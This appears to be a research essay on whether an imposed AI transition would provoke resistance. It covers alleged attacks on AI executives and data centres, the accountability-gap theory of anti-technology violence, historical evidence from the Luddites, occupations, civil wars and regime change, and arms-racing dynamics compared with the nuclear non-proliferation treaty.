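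Prosecutors allege that on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting the gate alight, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Altman was unharmed. Investigators say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to federal charges involving explosives and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new details about his mental health that month.

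Opposition to data centres was also among the grievances linked to a plot against a UFC fight at the White House on 14 June. Police and federal agents foiled the plot, and five people face charges of conspiracy to commit murder. Prosecutors said that one suspect had joined an online group that complained about government corruption, the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centres using up communities' water. Opposition to American support for Israel was another grievance in the case. Because the group had many other reasons to hate the government, the case is weak evidence of resistance to AI.

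More Americans have damaged equipment than attacked people. Flock sells cameras that record car licence plates and use AI to track people, and police forces around the country can search its network. *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a growing campaign of vandalism against the cameras and reports that at least 135,000 are installed in the United States. People had destroyed more than 240 of them by early September 2026, or about one in 560. The vandals mostly object to surveillance, and they might feel the same about cameras that used no AI.

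#### Is it a campaign?

McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, reviewed this record for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to Exame's report on the assessment, both April attacks meet CSIS's definition of terrorism, which is violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating a wider audience. But nobody had died, and there was no evidence that an organisation was directing the attacks or that independent attackers were copying one another. The assessment lists signs that would change this judgement, including coordination, repeated use of the same methods, open support for violence among organised groups, and a spreading belief that protests and elections cannot stop the technology.

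Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, sees the attack on Altman as part of a longer escalation. He defines anti-technology extremism as the belief that technology threatens humanity's material security, sense of identity and survival, and should be eliminated. People who hold this view tend to see technology as one vast machine and AI as its most powerful symbol. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) traces two kinds of violence back for decades: attacks on infrastructure and companies, and attacks on individuals such as executives and researchers. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, carried out attacks of the second kind from 1978 until his arrest in 1996.

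Lubrano's recent cases are mostly European and received less attention than the attack on Altman. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, and cut the power to arms factories there. The German group Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged a Tesla factory's power supply in 2024, caused a blackout in Berlin early in 2026. These groups belong to an older anarchist tradition and would probably have attacked something even without AI.

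Lubrano says that the number of people with such views has quietly risen over the past fifteen years, but he acknowledges that nobody has compiled a global database of attacks and that officials and scholars have often misclassified them. The escalation could therefore partly reflect increased attention. CSIS and Lubrano disagree less than their titles suggest, because attacks can become more frequent without anyone coordinating them. Without a consistent count, though, it is hard to say how much more frequent they have become.

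### Sabotage at work

Workers could undermine AI far more easily than outsiders because they already have access to the systems. Software vendors sometimes publish surveys in which many employees admit to sabotaging their employer's AI plans. These surveys deserve little weight because the vendors sell help with getting staff to use AI, and they may count an employee who ignores a chatbot as a saboteur. There is little independent evidence that workers deliberately damage or disrupt AI systems.

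In April 2026 a fire destroyed much of the stock of a distribution warehouse in Ontario, California, and did an estimated $500 million of damage. Federal prosecutors accuse a warehouse worker of starting it over low pay. The worker did not mention AI, but Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues that a worker who blamed automation could act in much the same way. Veilleux-Lepage also notes that there is no documented case of an AI researcher or developer planning or committing political violence. Several have resigned over safety, a form of protest that the steering actor can survive more easily than violence.

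### The accountability gap

Veilleux-Lepage has also proposed the most developed explanation of why AI might provoke violence. He observes that AI spreads decisions over a long chain of people, none of whom clearly caused the resulting harm, and calls this an accountability gap. For example, a system refuses someone's benefits claim because of choices its designers made months earlier, without knowing the claimant existed, or a worker loses a job to automation though no executive singled that worker out. People who have been harmed look for somebody to blame, and if the real decision-makers are hard to find, they turn to whoever or whatever represents AI most visibly.

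The second part of the explanation is that courts, regulators, unions and welfare systems, which can turn anger into claims and compromises, take years to adapt, while companies introduce AI within months. Victims may then conclude that they have no lawful route to redress. In his reading of research on political violence, the lack of such a route is the most consistent precondition for a grievance to turn violent. Abrams takes up this argument and adds that close ties between technology executives and the Trump administration make the problem worse, because people can no longer distinguish the industry from the government.

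Finally, attackers choose targets they can reach. Executives can hire bodyguards and companies can fortify their offices, so violence shifts to people with less protection. Veilleux-Lepage told Newsweek, in an article republished by the Miami Herald, that local officials have public home addresses, no security detail and almost no place in the plans of counterterrorism agencies. When a councillor votes on a data centre, residents can also connect a remote industry to a decision made by a neighbour they can name.

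Veilleux-Lepage presents this as a framework for thinking about cases. He does not test it against representative data or claim to predict when violence will happen, and his cases come mainly from North America and Western Europe. He addresses the objection that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He answers that the grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient.

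That is a weak claim about individuals. If every attacker holds a grievance shared by a fraction g of the population, a person with that grievance is 1/g times as likely to attack as the average person. That factor is 2 for the half of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, and only about 1.2 for the 83% who do not trust the government to do what is right most of the time. Police therefore cannot use these grievances to decide whom to watch. The grievances might still make a whole country more violent, but testing that would require comparing countries or periods.

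The accountability gap also does not easily explain the Indianapolis shooting. A data centre has an owner, an address and a public record of who approved it, so residents who object to one know whom to blame. An attacker angry about water or noise in the neighbourhood would not have been searching for a substitute culprit. The theory fits better if the attacker was angry about AI in general and chose Gibson because he was within reach, but the note does not show which was the case. The protection that executives acquired after the attack on Altman cannot explain the shooting either, because the shooting happened four days before that attack. However, some executives had already hired more guards after the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, in 2024.

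Americans who oppose data centres have had considerable success through ordinary politics. According to the CSIS assessment, parties and civic groups have also given people alternatives to violence by taking up complaints about AI. People who want to stop the most advanced AI altogether have fewer political options, because a town that refuses a data centre can't stop a company from training a model elsewhere. Veilleux-Lepage's argument about closed channels may therefore apply better to people who fear AI itself than to the neighbours of a data centre, although the neighbours are far more numerous.

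### Machine-breakers and phone masts

Earlier attacks on technology give some sense of scale. English textile workers destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of the Luddite campaign, which began in 1811. In the Captain Swing riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers in much of southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines, which were taking away the winter work they lived on.

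In 2020, the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth published a study of the Swing riots that used new data on where farmers had adopted threshing machines. Places with more machines had more riots. Farmers already facing unrest might have bought machines, or something else might have caused both, so the economists also used the share of heavy soil in each parish, which influenced adoption but had no obvious way of causing riots by itself. They concluded that the machines were an important cause of the unrest. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work, and the machines had a stronger effect where the enclosure of common land had already made labourers poorer.

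This is better evidence than anything available about AI, and it favours an explanation based on livelihoods. Differences in lost work can explain why some parishes rioted and others did not, but lack of a voice cannot, because farm labourers had practically no say in Parliament anywhere in England in 1830. Lack of a voice could still have been a necessary background condition, since labourers with votes might have demanded relief instead of rioting. Veilleux-Lepage cites historical work suggesting that violence against machines receded once governments introduced regulation and welfare, though historians dispute the record. He also cites a finding that the Swing rioters delayed the spread of threshing machines in the counties they affected, which might encourage imitators if it were widely known.

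In 2020, a false theory that 5G, the new generation of mobile phone networks, was causing COVID-19 led people to attack phone masts in Britain. By Veilleux-Lepage's account, they destroyed about 90 that year. They had suffered no harm from 5G, and explaining how masts were approved would have been pointless as long as they thought the authorities were part of the plot. A steering actor that obeyed every rule could face the same problem if enough people believed a false story about it.

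Masts and licence plate cameras also stand unattended, and a person can damage one alone. Like the farmers who quietly underpaid their tithe in James Scott's Malaysian village, the vandals need no organisation. Data centres usually have fences and guards. The gap between 90 masts or 240 cameras and a single occupied building site in Amsterdam therefore reflects opportunity as much as strength of feeling. If data centres were as exposed as roadside cameras, they might be damaged much more often, even if public opinion stayed the same.

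### Legitimacy and other explanations

People who oppose AI usually give several reasons at once. Gallup's respondents objected to data centres mainly because of their water and energy use, pollution and rising utility bills. The Soufan Center, which monitors threats online, found anger about wealth, jobs, decision-making that people considered undemocratic, and officials who did not seem to care. Polls and scans of social media can show that these complaints occur together, but not which of them would be enough on its own to sustain opposition.

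In Spain's Aragon region, where American companies are building a European hub for data centres, residents have mostly blamed elected officials rather than the companies. The Soufan Center sees a similar pattern in Finland, France, Chile and the Netherlands, and concludes that people's main grievance is often that institutions meant to protect their interests have failed to respond. That is close to a complaint about legitimacy. But residents might blame officials simply because officials are nearby, can be voted out and can still say no to the projects, while Amazon's headquarters is thousands of kilometres away.

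Fear of extinction is the clearest motive in the Altman case. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) recounts that before the attack Moreno-Gama said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Someone who believes this has a reason to stop OpenAI even if voters have approved everything it does. Legitimacy might still matter, because a person who trusted governments to deal with the danger would have less reason to act alone. Moreno-Gama had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, so he knew of a lawful alternative, and the group disowned the attack. His mental state may also have mattered. If the allegations are true, several motives may each have been sufficient, and this single case cannot show which one was needed.

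Abrams argues that AI executives make such violence more likely when they warn of catastrophe while continuing to build. The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) reports that Veilleux-Lepage made a similar complaint at a George Washington University event in July. He criticized "AI evangelism", the message that AI will inevitably change everything, which he thinks leaves vulnerable people feeling that violence is their only recourse. Przeworski's work on dictatorships suggests the opposite effect, since people who see no alternative tend to give in. Both could be right, because a sense of inevitability may quiet most people and drive a very few to desperation. Toning down warnings of catastrophe would be a poor remedy if the warnings were accurate.

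Other groups use opposition to AI to promote their own causes. According to the CSIS assessment, white supremacists in Michigan and Texas have put up banners and stickers that combine opposition to data centres with hatred of Jews, and foreign governments may see a similar opportunity. A more legitimate transition would reduce these groups' audience without changing their aims.

Policy changes now under way could help to separate the explanations. Florida's law removes one material cost, the risk that residents will pay for a data centre's electricity, but gives them no new power to refuse a data centre. If opposition there falls well below that in similar states, electricity bills mattered a great deal. A state that gave residents a binding vote but left the costs with them would test the effect of having a say. Comparing the two would take care, because politicians tend to pass such laws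 where opposition is already strong. The comparison would also have to rely on lawsuits, recall votes and cancelled projects, which are numerous enough to study this way, because there are only a few attacks a year.

Police responses may also affect how legitimate the transition seems to people. Abrams reports that American law enforcement agencies have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security. Lubrano, Veilleux-Lepage and the CSIS assessment all warn against treating peaceful opponents as extremists. If people who speak at planning meetings learn that the police are watching them, some will stop coming, and those who are still angry will have lost the most obvious lawful place to object.

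## What past occupations and civil wars show about armed resistance to imposed rule

An insurgency is organised, sustained armed resistance to a ruling power, as distinct from an isolated attack such as shooting at a councillor's house. Foreign and usurping rulers have sometimes faced insurgencies and sometimes hardly any resistance, and political scientists have two main explanations for the difference. One is that people fight out of grievance, because the rule is unjust or alien. The other is that unjust rule is common, and people fight when they have the opportunity, where the state is too weak to stop them. The argument against imposing an AI transition depends mostly on grievance. If opportunity matters more, competent police could prevent an insurgency even if most of the population hated the steering actor.

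### Grievance and opportunity

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, compared the two explanations using data on 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. They counted a conflict as a civil war if a state fought an organised group that wanted power or a change of policy, and at least 1,000 people died, including at least 100 on each side. They found 127 such wars.

Grievance does not seem to decide where civil wars start. Fearon and Laitin found that, among countries with similar incomes, civil wars were no more likely in dictatorships than in democracies. They were also no more likely in states that discriminated against minority languages or religions, in ethnically or religiously diverse countries, or in very unequal ones, although the data on inequality were poor. Regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features had 68% greater odds of a civil war than full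 autocracies, where people presumably had at least as many grievances.

Other features of a country mattered a great deal. The table gives the estimated chance that a civil war starts within ten years in an otherwise typical country.

| Feature | Lower-risk country | Higher-risk country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 1% (90th percentile) | 18% (10th percentile) |
| Population | 6.4% (1.4 million people) | 16.4% (56.3 million people) |
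| Terrain | 6.5% (no mountains) | 13.2% (about half mountainous) |
| Oil | 10% (not a major exporter) | 21% (major exporter) |

Fearon and Laitin argue that insurgent forces, which often number in the hundreds or a few thousand, survive only if they can hide and local people do not report them. Poor states have fewer roads and worse police, and their soldiers are more likely to loot or to punish whole villages, which drives people to join the rebels. In Fearon and Laitin's account, local people do not have to sympathise with the rebels, because rebels who know who is doing what in a village can frighten people into silence.

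Fearon and Laitin accepted that grievances often motivate rebels, but denied that knowing how aggrieved a country is helps to predict civil war. In a country of ten million adults, a rebel force of 1,000 is one adult in 10,000. If nearly every country has that many people angry enough to fight, differences in anger cannot explain where wars start, even if every fighter is angry.

Critics have replied that national averages hide the grievances that matter. A state that excludes one small minority may look on average much like a state that excludes nobody. In 2010, Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min used data on which ethnic groups had a share in central government and found that groups shut out of power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had lost it recently. If recent loss of power is what provokes rebellion, governments and elites that an AI transition pushed aside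 would be more dangerous than people who never had much influence.

It is also unclear why income matters. Fearon and Laitin thought it mainly reflects the strength of the police and army, but they acknowledged that poverty also makes it easier to recruit young men, and they could not fully separate the two. Richer governments also provide more services, so their citizens may be more willing to accept their rule. Even Collier (2009), an economist who favoured explanations based on opportunity, wrote that global data sets have severe limitations and should complement research inside countries.

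The colonial empires are the closest these data come to imposed rule, and 13 of the 127 wars were fought against colonial rulers. Fearon and Laitin pointed out that the empires had governed the same peoples for many years before the Second World War with fairly little rebellion, and that oppression did not suddenly worsen afterwards. The war weakened the imperial states, and the new United Nations system supported independence movements. This favours opportunity as the explanation, but the UN's support was partly a matter of legitimacy. Rebels gain backers when foreign governments stop accepting a kind of rule, and opponents of an AI transition that most governments condemned could gain backers in the same way.

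### Why some occupations succeed

*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) examines 24 military occupations since 1815 in which the occupier meant to leave eventually, which excludes colonies and annexations. Edelstein counted an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's interests in the long run at an acceptable cost. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed.

Edelstein argued that occupations usually need years to work, but nationalist resentment grows the longer they last. He identified three conditions that buy an occupier time:

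- The population sees that it needs help, usually because war has destroyed the country. Five of the seven occupations where this was true succeeded, while eleven of the thirteen where people needed no help failed.
- Both sides fear the same external enemy. Six of seven such occupations succeeded, compared with one of eleven that faced no threat.
- The occupier can convince people that it will leave. Four of the six occupiers who managed this succeeded. None of the twelve who clearly failed to do so had a full success.

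These counts are less informative than they look. All seven cases of a shared enemy date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, so something else about those years might explain the successes. Edelstein also judged both the conditions and the outcomes himself, and knowing that an occupier left on good terms makes it easier to call its promise to leave credible.

#### Germany and Japan against Iraq

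After 1945, Germans and Japanese were exhausted by war and afraid of the Soviet Union. The United States initially sent 450,000 troops to Japan, stayed for almost seven years, and kept the emperor as a symbolic leader, which reduced opposition. In Iraq after 2003, many people never thought the occupation was necessary. Iraqis and Americans had no common enemy, and many Iraqis doubted that the United States would hand over power to a truly independent government.

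International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* adds that Japan and West Germany were already industrialised and had little ethnic diversity, whereas the fall of Iraq's government led to violent conflict between Sunni and Shia. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and, by conservative estimates, over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army in 2003, which humiliated many trained men, left them without work, and removed the force that might have controlled them. Because grievance and the opportunity to rebel increased together, the Iraqi case doesn't show which mattered more.

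Korea is a more useful comparison, because the United States occupied its southern half while it was also occupying Japan. The war had left Korea relatively unscathed. Koreans had just escaped decades of Japanese rule and wanted independence, and the public was more sceptical of the Americans than the Korean elite was. Edelstein counted the occupation as a mixed success because of popular resistance. Whether people believed they needed an occupier seems to have mattered, although the Americans also governed southern Korea badly.

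Scholars disagree about why people come to see an occupation as legitimate. The historian John Dower argued that Japan's neighbours and the Japanese themselves accepted the American occupation as legitimate because Japan had been the aggressor. Edelstein thought people are more pragmatic and will call an occupation legitimate if it makes them safe. The sociologist Michael Hechter argued similarly in *Alien Rule* (2013) that people come to accept foreign rulers who govern effectively and fairly. His cases include medieval Genoa, which brought in outsiders to govern it, and Japan's colonies, where Taiwanese resisted less than Koreans. Genoa chose its outsiders, so it shows that people can accept alien rule, but not that they will accept it when it is forced on them.

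### Replacing a foreign government

An outside power can also depose a government and leave a new one in charge. In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes examined 70 such cases from the twentieth century. Sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms rarely made a country democratic unless it was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Interveners usually target poor, divided countries that lack these conditions.

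Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, objected that they counted only cases in which the intervener forcibly removed a leader. This excludes the settlement that ended the war in Bosnia and American pressure on El Salvador's government in the 1980s, after which democracy arguably improved. But it also excludes failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, and Peceny suspected that adding all the missing cases might not change the overall result.

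Downes (2023) studied foreign-imposed regime changes over two centuries in *Catastrophic Success* and found that they make civil war and the violent removal of the country's leaders more likely. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, more than 40% of states that experience a foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years.

The 40% figure is far above the 11% that Fearon and Laitin estimated for a country with a median income, and more than twice the 18% for a very poor one. The comparison overstates the effect of regime change, because the 40% includes fighting that was part of removing the old government. The two figures also cover different periods, and a state that a foreign power can overthrow was probably already fragile. Regime change probably still has some effect, but a smaller one than the difference between 11% and 40%.

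In a passage quoted in Washington Monthly's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011), Downes argues that regime change inevitably favours some groups and alienates others, and that interveners usually know little about the politics of the country they are changing. This explanation has little to do with the interveners being foreign. An AI transition would also create winners and losers inside each country, and a steering actor that dealt with only one faction of a foreign elite could start a fight it did not understand.

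### Whose side civilians take

Civilians' opinions of a ruler might not matter if rebels can survive by frightening them. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) tested whether those opinions matter by surveying villages in five provinces in the part of Afghanistan where the Taliban were strongest. An earlier version of the paper (Lyall, Imai and Blair 2011) gives the sample as 2,754 men in 204 villages.

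Asking these men which side they supported would have endangered them and produced unreliable answers, so the researchers asked about policies such as prison reform. They varied whether they said that the Taliban or the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led foreign troops, had endorsed the policy. If a man liked a policy less when ISAF had endorsed it, they took this as a sign that he did not support ISAF.

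Of the men surveyed, 37% said ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33% said the Taliban had. Harm by ISAF reduced support for ISAF and increased support for the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF, and it reduced support for the Taliban only marginally. Lyall and his colleagues suggest that people blame circumstances for harm by their own group but see harm by outsiders as proof of the outsiders' character.

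In its own records, ISAF blamed the Taliban for 89% of incidents that killed or injured civilians. Villagers divided the blame much more evenly, partly because they also counted damaged property. Some may also have blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs, which they thought would not have been there without the foreigners. If so, a foreign enforcer could lose support for violence it did not commit. Compensation seemed to help, although ISAF had offered it to only a few of the people it harmed.

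The direction of cause is uncertain, since men who already disliked ISAF may have been readier to report that it had harmed them. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín avoided this problem in a 2018 study of the Vietnam War. The American military used an algorithm to score each hamlet's security, and the rounded score influenced where its planes dropped bombs. Nearly identical hamlets could therefore be bombed different amounts if their scores fell on either side of a rounding threshold. Bombing increased the communists' military and political activity and weakened local government. Dell and Querubín also compared places on either side of a boundary between military regions. Insurgents attacked more where American forces relied on overwhelming firepower than where they put more effort into winning people over, though other differences between the regions might have contributed.

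Fair procedure can matter as well as restraint. Eli Berman and co-authors studied an experiment that reduced election fraud in randomly chosen parts of Afghanistan. People in those places became more likely to call Afghanistan a democracy and said they were more willing to report insurgents to the security forces. Because the places were chosen at random, this is the closest any of these studies comes to a direct test of the claim that legitimacy reduces insurgency. But it measured what people said they would do, and promising to report insurgents is less risky than reporting them.

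The Afghan experiment also suggests that grievance and opportunity are less separate than the debate over civil wars implies. Insurgents rely on local people not to inform on them, so a ruler who seems fair may find it easier to learn where they are. In that case, legitimacy reduces the opportunity to rebel, much as it makes laboratory staff more likely to report a hidden violation.

### The four ways of imposing a transition

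Insurgency is least likely if companies build very powerful AI without a public decision. The leading firms are in rich countries, where there have been almost no civil wars, and companies do not bomb or arrest people. Opponents there can use courts and elections, and so far very few individuals have turned to violence instead.

A state with a decisive lead in AI would run a greater risk of armed resistance, depending on how it used the lead. If it left other governments in office but told them to close their laboratories, they would have to enforce its orders on their own citizens. Edelstein found that occupiers who ruled through local officials had mixed results, because the officials could look like puppets, as they did in Haiti under American occupation from 1915 to 1934. If the state overthrew governments that refused, the record of foreign-imposed regime change would apply almost directly.

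The leading state would also struggle to convince others that its dominance was temporary. By one count, Britain declared almost 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that it intended to leave Egypt, but it did not leave fully until 1954. A leader who offers to share power over AI later is asking others to trust a similar promise.

A coalition that enforces a halt comes closest to meeting Edelstein's condition of a common threat if people in the holdout state also fear AI. Edelstein thought the most promising way for an occupier to make its withdrawal credible was to hand back control as people cooperate, without setting a date. The agreement proposed by MIRI's staff includes a similar promise to stop using force once the prohibited work stops. A strike that killed civilians could undo these advantages. If people elsewhere react like the Afghan villagers, it would strengthen the holdout government,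 even if that government had put its data centre in the middle of a city.

When American troops left Cuba in 1902, the United States kept a right to return if there was unrest. That gave the Liberal party, which had lost an election, a reason to cause unrest, and the Americans came back in 1906. A treaty that lets outsiders intervene on evidence of a secret AI project would similarly give a government's domestic opponents a reason to fabricate that evidence.

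If a single group stopped everyone else with one act, insurgents would have little to fight. The group would hold no territory, and shooting officials who had no part in the act would not reverse it. If the group had to keep monitoring the world to maintain the effect, its staff and equipment would become targets, but its own government would probably reach them before insurgents did.

### Which conditions for insurgency AI might supply

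Outside backing for rebels is the condition that an AI transition could most easily create. A rival of the leading state would have a strong reason to arm that state's opponents in third countries, much as both sides did in the Cold War. But outside powers can also protect governments. Before 1990, civil wars began at a rate of 0.65 per 100 country-years in France's former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa, where French troops would defend the rulers, and 2.4 elsewhere in the region. After allowing for other differences, Fearon and Laitin's estimate of this effect fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

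Whether force was indiscriminate would depend on the enforcer's choices. Inspections and export controls injure nobody, and even an attack on an isolated chip facility might cause few deaths. The risk of indiscriminate force would increase if a holdout state dispersed its chips among ordinary buildings, because the enforcer would have to choose between letting the work continue and hitting civilians.

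Large job losses could leave many young men without prospects, but there is only weak evidence that this leads to insurgency. After accounting for income, Fearon and Laitin found no clear effect of the share of young men in the population or of boys' schooling. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020), a randomised trial of 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar, found that job training improved livelihoods only modestly and had little effect on which side people supported. Unemployment did contribute to the Swing riots in England, but those were brief and local.

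AI would probably not weaken rich states' reach and might extend it by making surveillance cheaper. Poor states are more vulnerable, particularly if automation elsewhere destroyed the export industries they tax. Fearon and Laitin also thought that oil states are weaker than other states with similar incomes, because rulers who live off oil have little need to build a bureaucracy that reaches into society. A government that came to depend on taxing a few AI companies might neglect its administration in the same way, though this would probably take decades.

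Sanctuary is the condition least likely to exist where most AI development happens. Insurgents do best in remote rural areas, since city residents can inform on them anonymously. A state outside an AI agreement could easily shelter researchers, but those who move abroad to keep working are evading the agreement and have no need to fight.

### How far the comparison holds

An AI transition might occupy no territory and kill no one, in which case most of the evidence from Afghanistan and Vietnam would not apply, because it concerns how people respond when a combatant harms their relatives or homes. Foreign soldiers at a checkpoint also remind people every day who is in charge, while almost nobody would notice a limit on training runs. Berman's experiment is more relevant because it involved no new violence and changed only whether an election was fair.

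The civil war data leave out most of the resistance an AI transition might provoke. A strike, a leak or a sabotaged data centre would not count as a civil war because it would fall below the threshold of 1,000 deaths. The near absence of insurgency in rich countries is therefore good evidence against an armed uprising over AI there, but weak evidence against other forms of resistance. A rebel army needs enough fighters to wear down a state, whereas one employee with the right access might do serious damage to an AI project.

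An AI transition could also move faster than these conflicts did. The median civil war in Fearon and Laitin's data lasted about six years, and occupations fail slowly, as casualties and expenses mount and voters at home lose patience. A transition that took two or three years could finish before an insurgency had organised. The occupiers in Edelstein's study could also go home, and much of the resistance aimed to make them leave. If a company has already built very powerful AI and others can copy it, forcing that company to withdraw would not restore the world as it was before.

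## Racing and sabotage between states

A government can order its laboratories to speed up, or its intelligence services to disrupt a competitor's laboratories, within weeks, while an insurgency can take years to organise. It is less clear whether that decision would depend on the leading state's legitimacy or only on its power.

### Fear and threat

Two states can race even if neither thinks the other has done anything wrong. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, because they cannot be sure of its motives. They arm too, and the state ends up no safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, alarms few people because it cannot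 be used to invade.

Very powerful AI probably meets both of Jervis's conditions. The same chips could train a system that designs medicines or one that designs weapons, and a government that got such systems first might be able to disable a rival's defences before the rival caught up. If so, cautious governments would race out of fear, even against a leading state they regarded as legitimate.

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not power alone, and that a threat depends on a state's total resources, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. After 1945 the United States was the strongest country in the world, yet Western Europe allied with it against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but had an army nearby.

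Legitimacy could affect racing through perceived aggressive intentions, the last item on Walt's list, since a government that thinks a rival respects no limits will also expect it to be aggressive. But fear of a state doesn't always depend on whether it is seen as legitimate. China's leaders might accept that Americans are entitled to build whatever they like on their own territory and still be afraid of the result. Most governments regarded apartheid rule in South Africa as illegitimate, but few had any reason to fear a South African attack, and the response was boycotts and a ban on arms sales.

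Cases where a state's intentions changed but its power did not are hard to find. Early in 2025, Donald Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state. American power had hardly changed, but many Canadians stopped buying American goods. New tariffs explain part of this reaction, and a consumer boycott is much milder than an arms race. Still, the case suggests that people who have lived comfortably beside a powerful neighbour for generations can become alarmed when it claims to decide for their country.

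### Making power tolerable

In a 1999 article, Ian Hurd argued that states obey international rules for three reasons: coercion, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. He later studied the UN Security Council, which has no army and depends on states to carry out its decisions. One of his cases was Libya, which the Council sanctioned in 1992 for refusing to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that it could not expect a fair trial in Britain or the United States and offered a trial in a neutral country. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the sanctions unless the two countries agreed. In August Britain and the United States accepted a trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands.

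Libya had also courted African governments with money, so fairness was not their only motive. The case is still a warning for a coalition that wants to use sanctions to enforce a halt to AI development. The coalition would need the cooperation of countries with no AI projects of their own, and those countries could easily withdraw it if they came to see the enforcers as judges with a stake in the outcome.

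In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argued that after winning a major war, the strongest state can make its position last by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power and give weaker states a say. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership. His main example was the United States after 1945, with NATO and the new economic institutions. Walt's theory explains the same alliances by fear of the Soviet Union, and the two causes are hard to separate because they arose together.

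A state with a decisive lead in AI would find it harder to promise self-restraint credibly. NATO members could rely on American promises partly because the United States needed their bases and soldiers. A state that could overrule all its rivals combined might not need any other state, so others would have to trust its institutions to make it keep its promises.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth doubted that legitimacy constrains the strongest state much, even in ordinary times. In *World Out of Balance* (2008) they examined scholars' main arguments that the international system restrains the United States, including the harm from losing legitimacy, and found all of them weak. The Iraq war gives this view some support. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. Two months later the Council voted 14–0 to recognise them as occupying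 powers and lift most sanctions on Iraq. Governments that had opposed the war still wanted to trade and cooperate with Washington.

Other states did withhold support for the invasion of Iraq. Turkey's parliament would not let American troops attack from its territory, and relatively few countries sent large forces. Brooks and Wohlforth were also writing about a state that was already far ahead. A state seeking a decisive lead in AI must first get through a period when rivals can still catch up or sabotage it, so their argument may apply better to the leader after the race than during it.

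### The nuclear treaty as a test

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good test of whether unfairness drives states to arm, because it is openly unequal. It took effect in 1970 and allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had exploded one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. Indian officials have long objected to this bargain, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called it "nuclear apartheid".

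If the unfairness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explained who built weapons, states that objected to it should have built them more often than states that accepted it. Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons today, five had tested one before the treaty was written and Israel probably had one by 1967, so the treaty's unfairness cannot have motivated those six. That leaves India, Pakistan and North Korea, along with South Africa, which built six weapons but dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

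India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all had pressing security reasons to build nuclear weapons. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear weapon two years later. Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971 and began its programme soon afterwards. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left it, and regarded the United States as its main enemy throughout. South Africa was isolated and feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola.

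In contrast, neither Brazil nor Argentina built a bomb, although both denounced the treaty as discriminatory, stayed out of it for decades and developed technology that could have led to one. They were rivals but not mortal enemies, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, although its unequal terms had not changed. In a 2004 statistical study, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way similarly found that states with long-standing rivals and enough industrial capacity were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

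More than 180 states without nuclear weapons live under the treaty's unequal terms. A complaint that nearly all of them share cannot explain why a few act on it, as with grievances and civil war in Fearon and Laitin's data. Dependence on a strong ally also kept some states from building nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan stopped weapons work in the 1970s under American pressure, which was hard to resist because they relied on the United States for protection.

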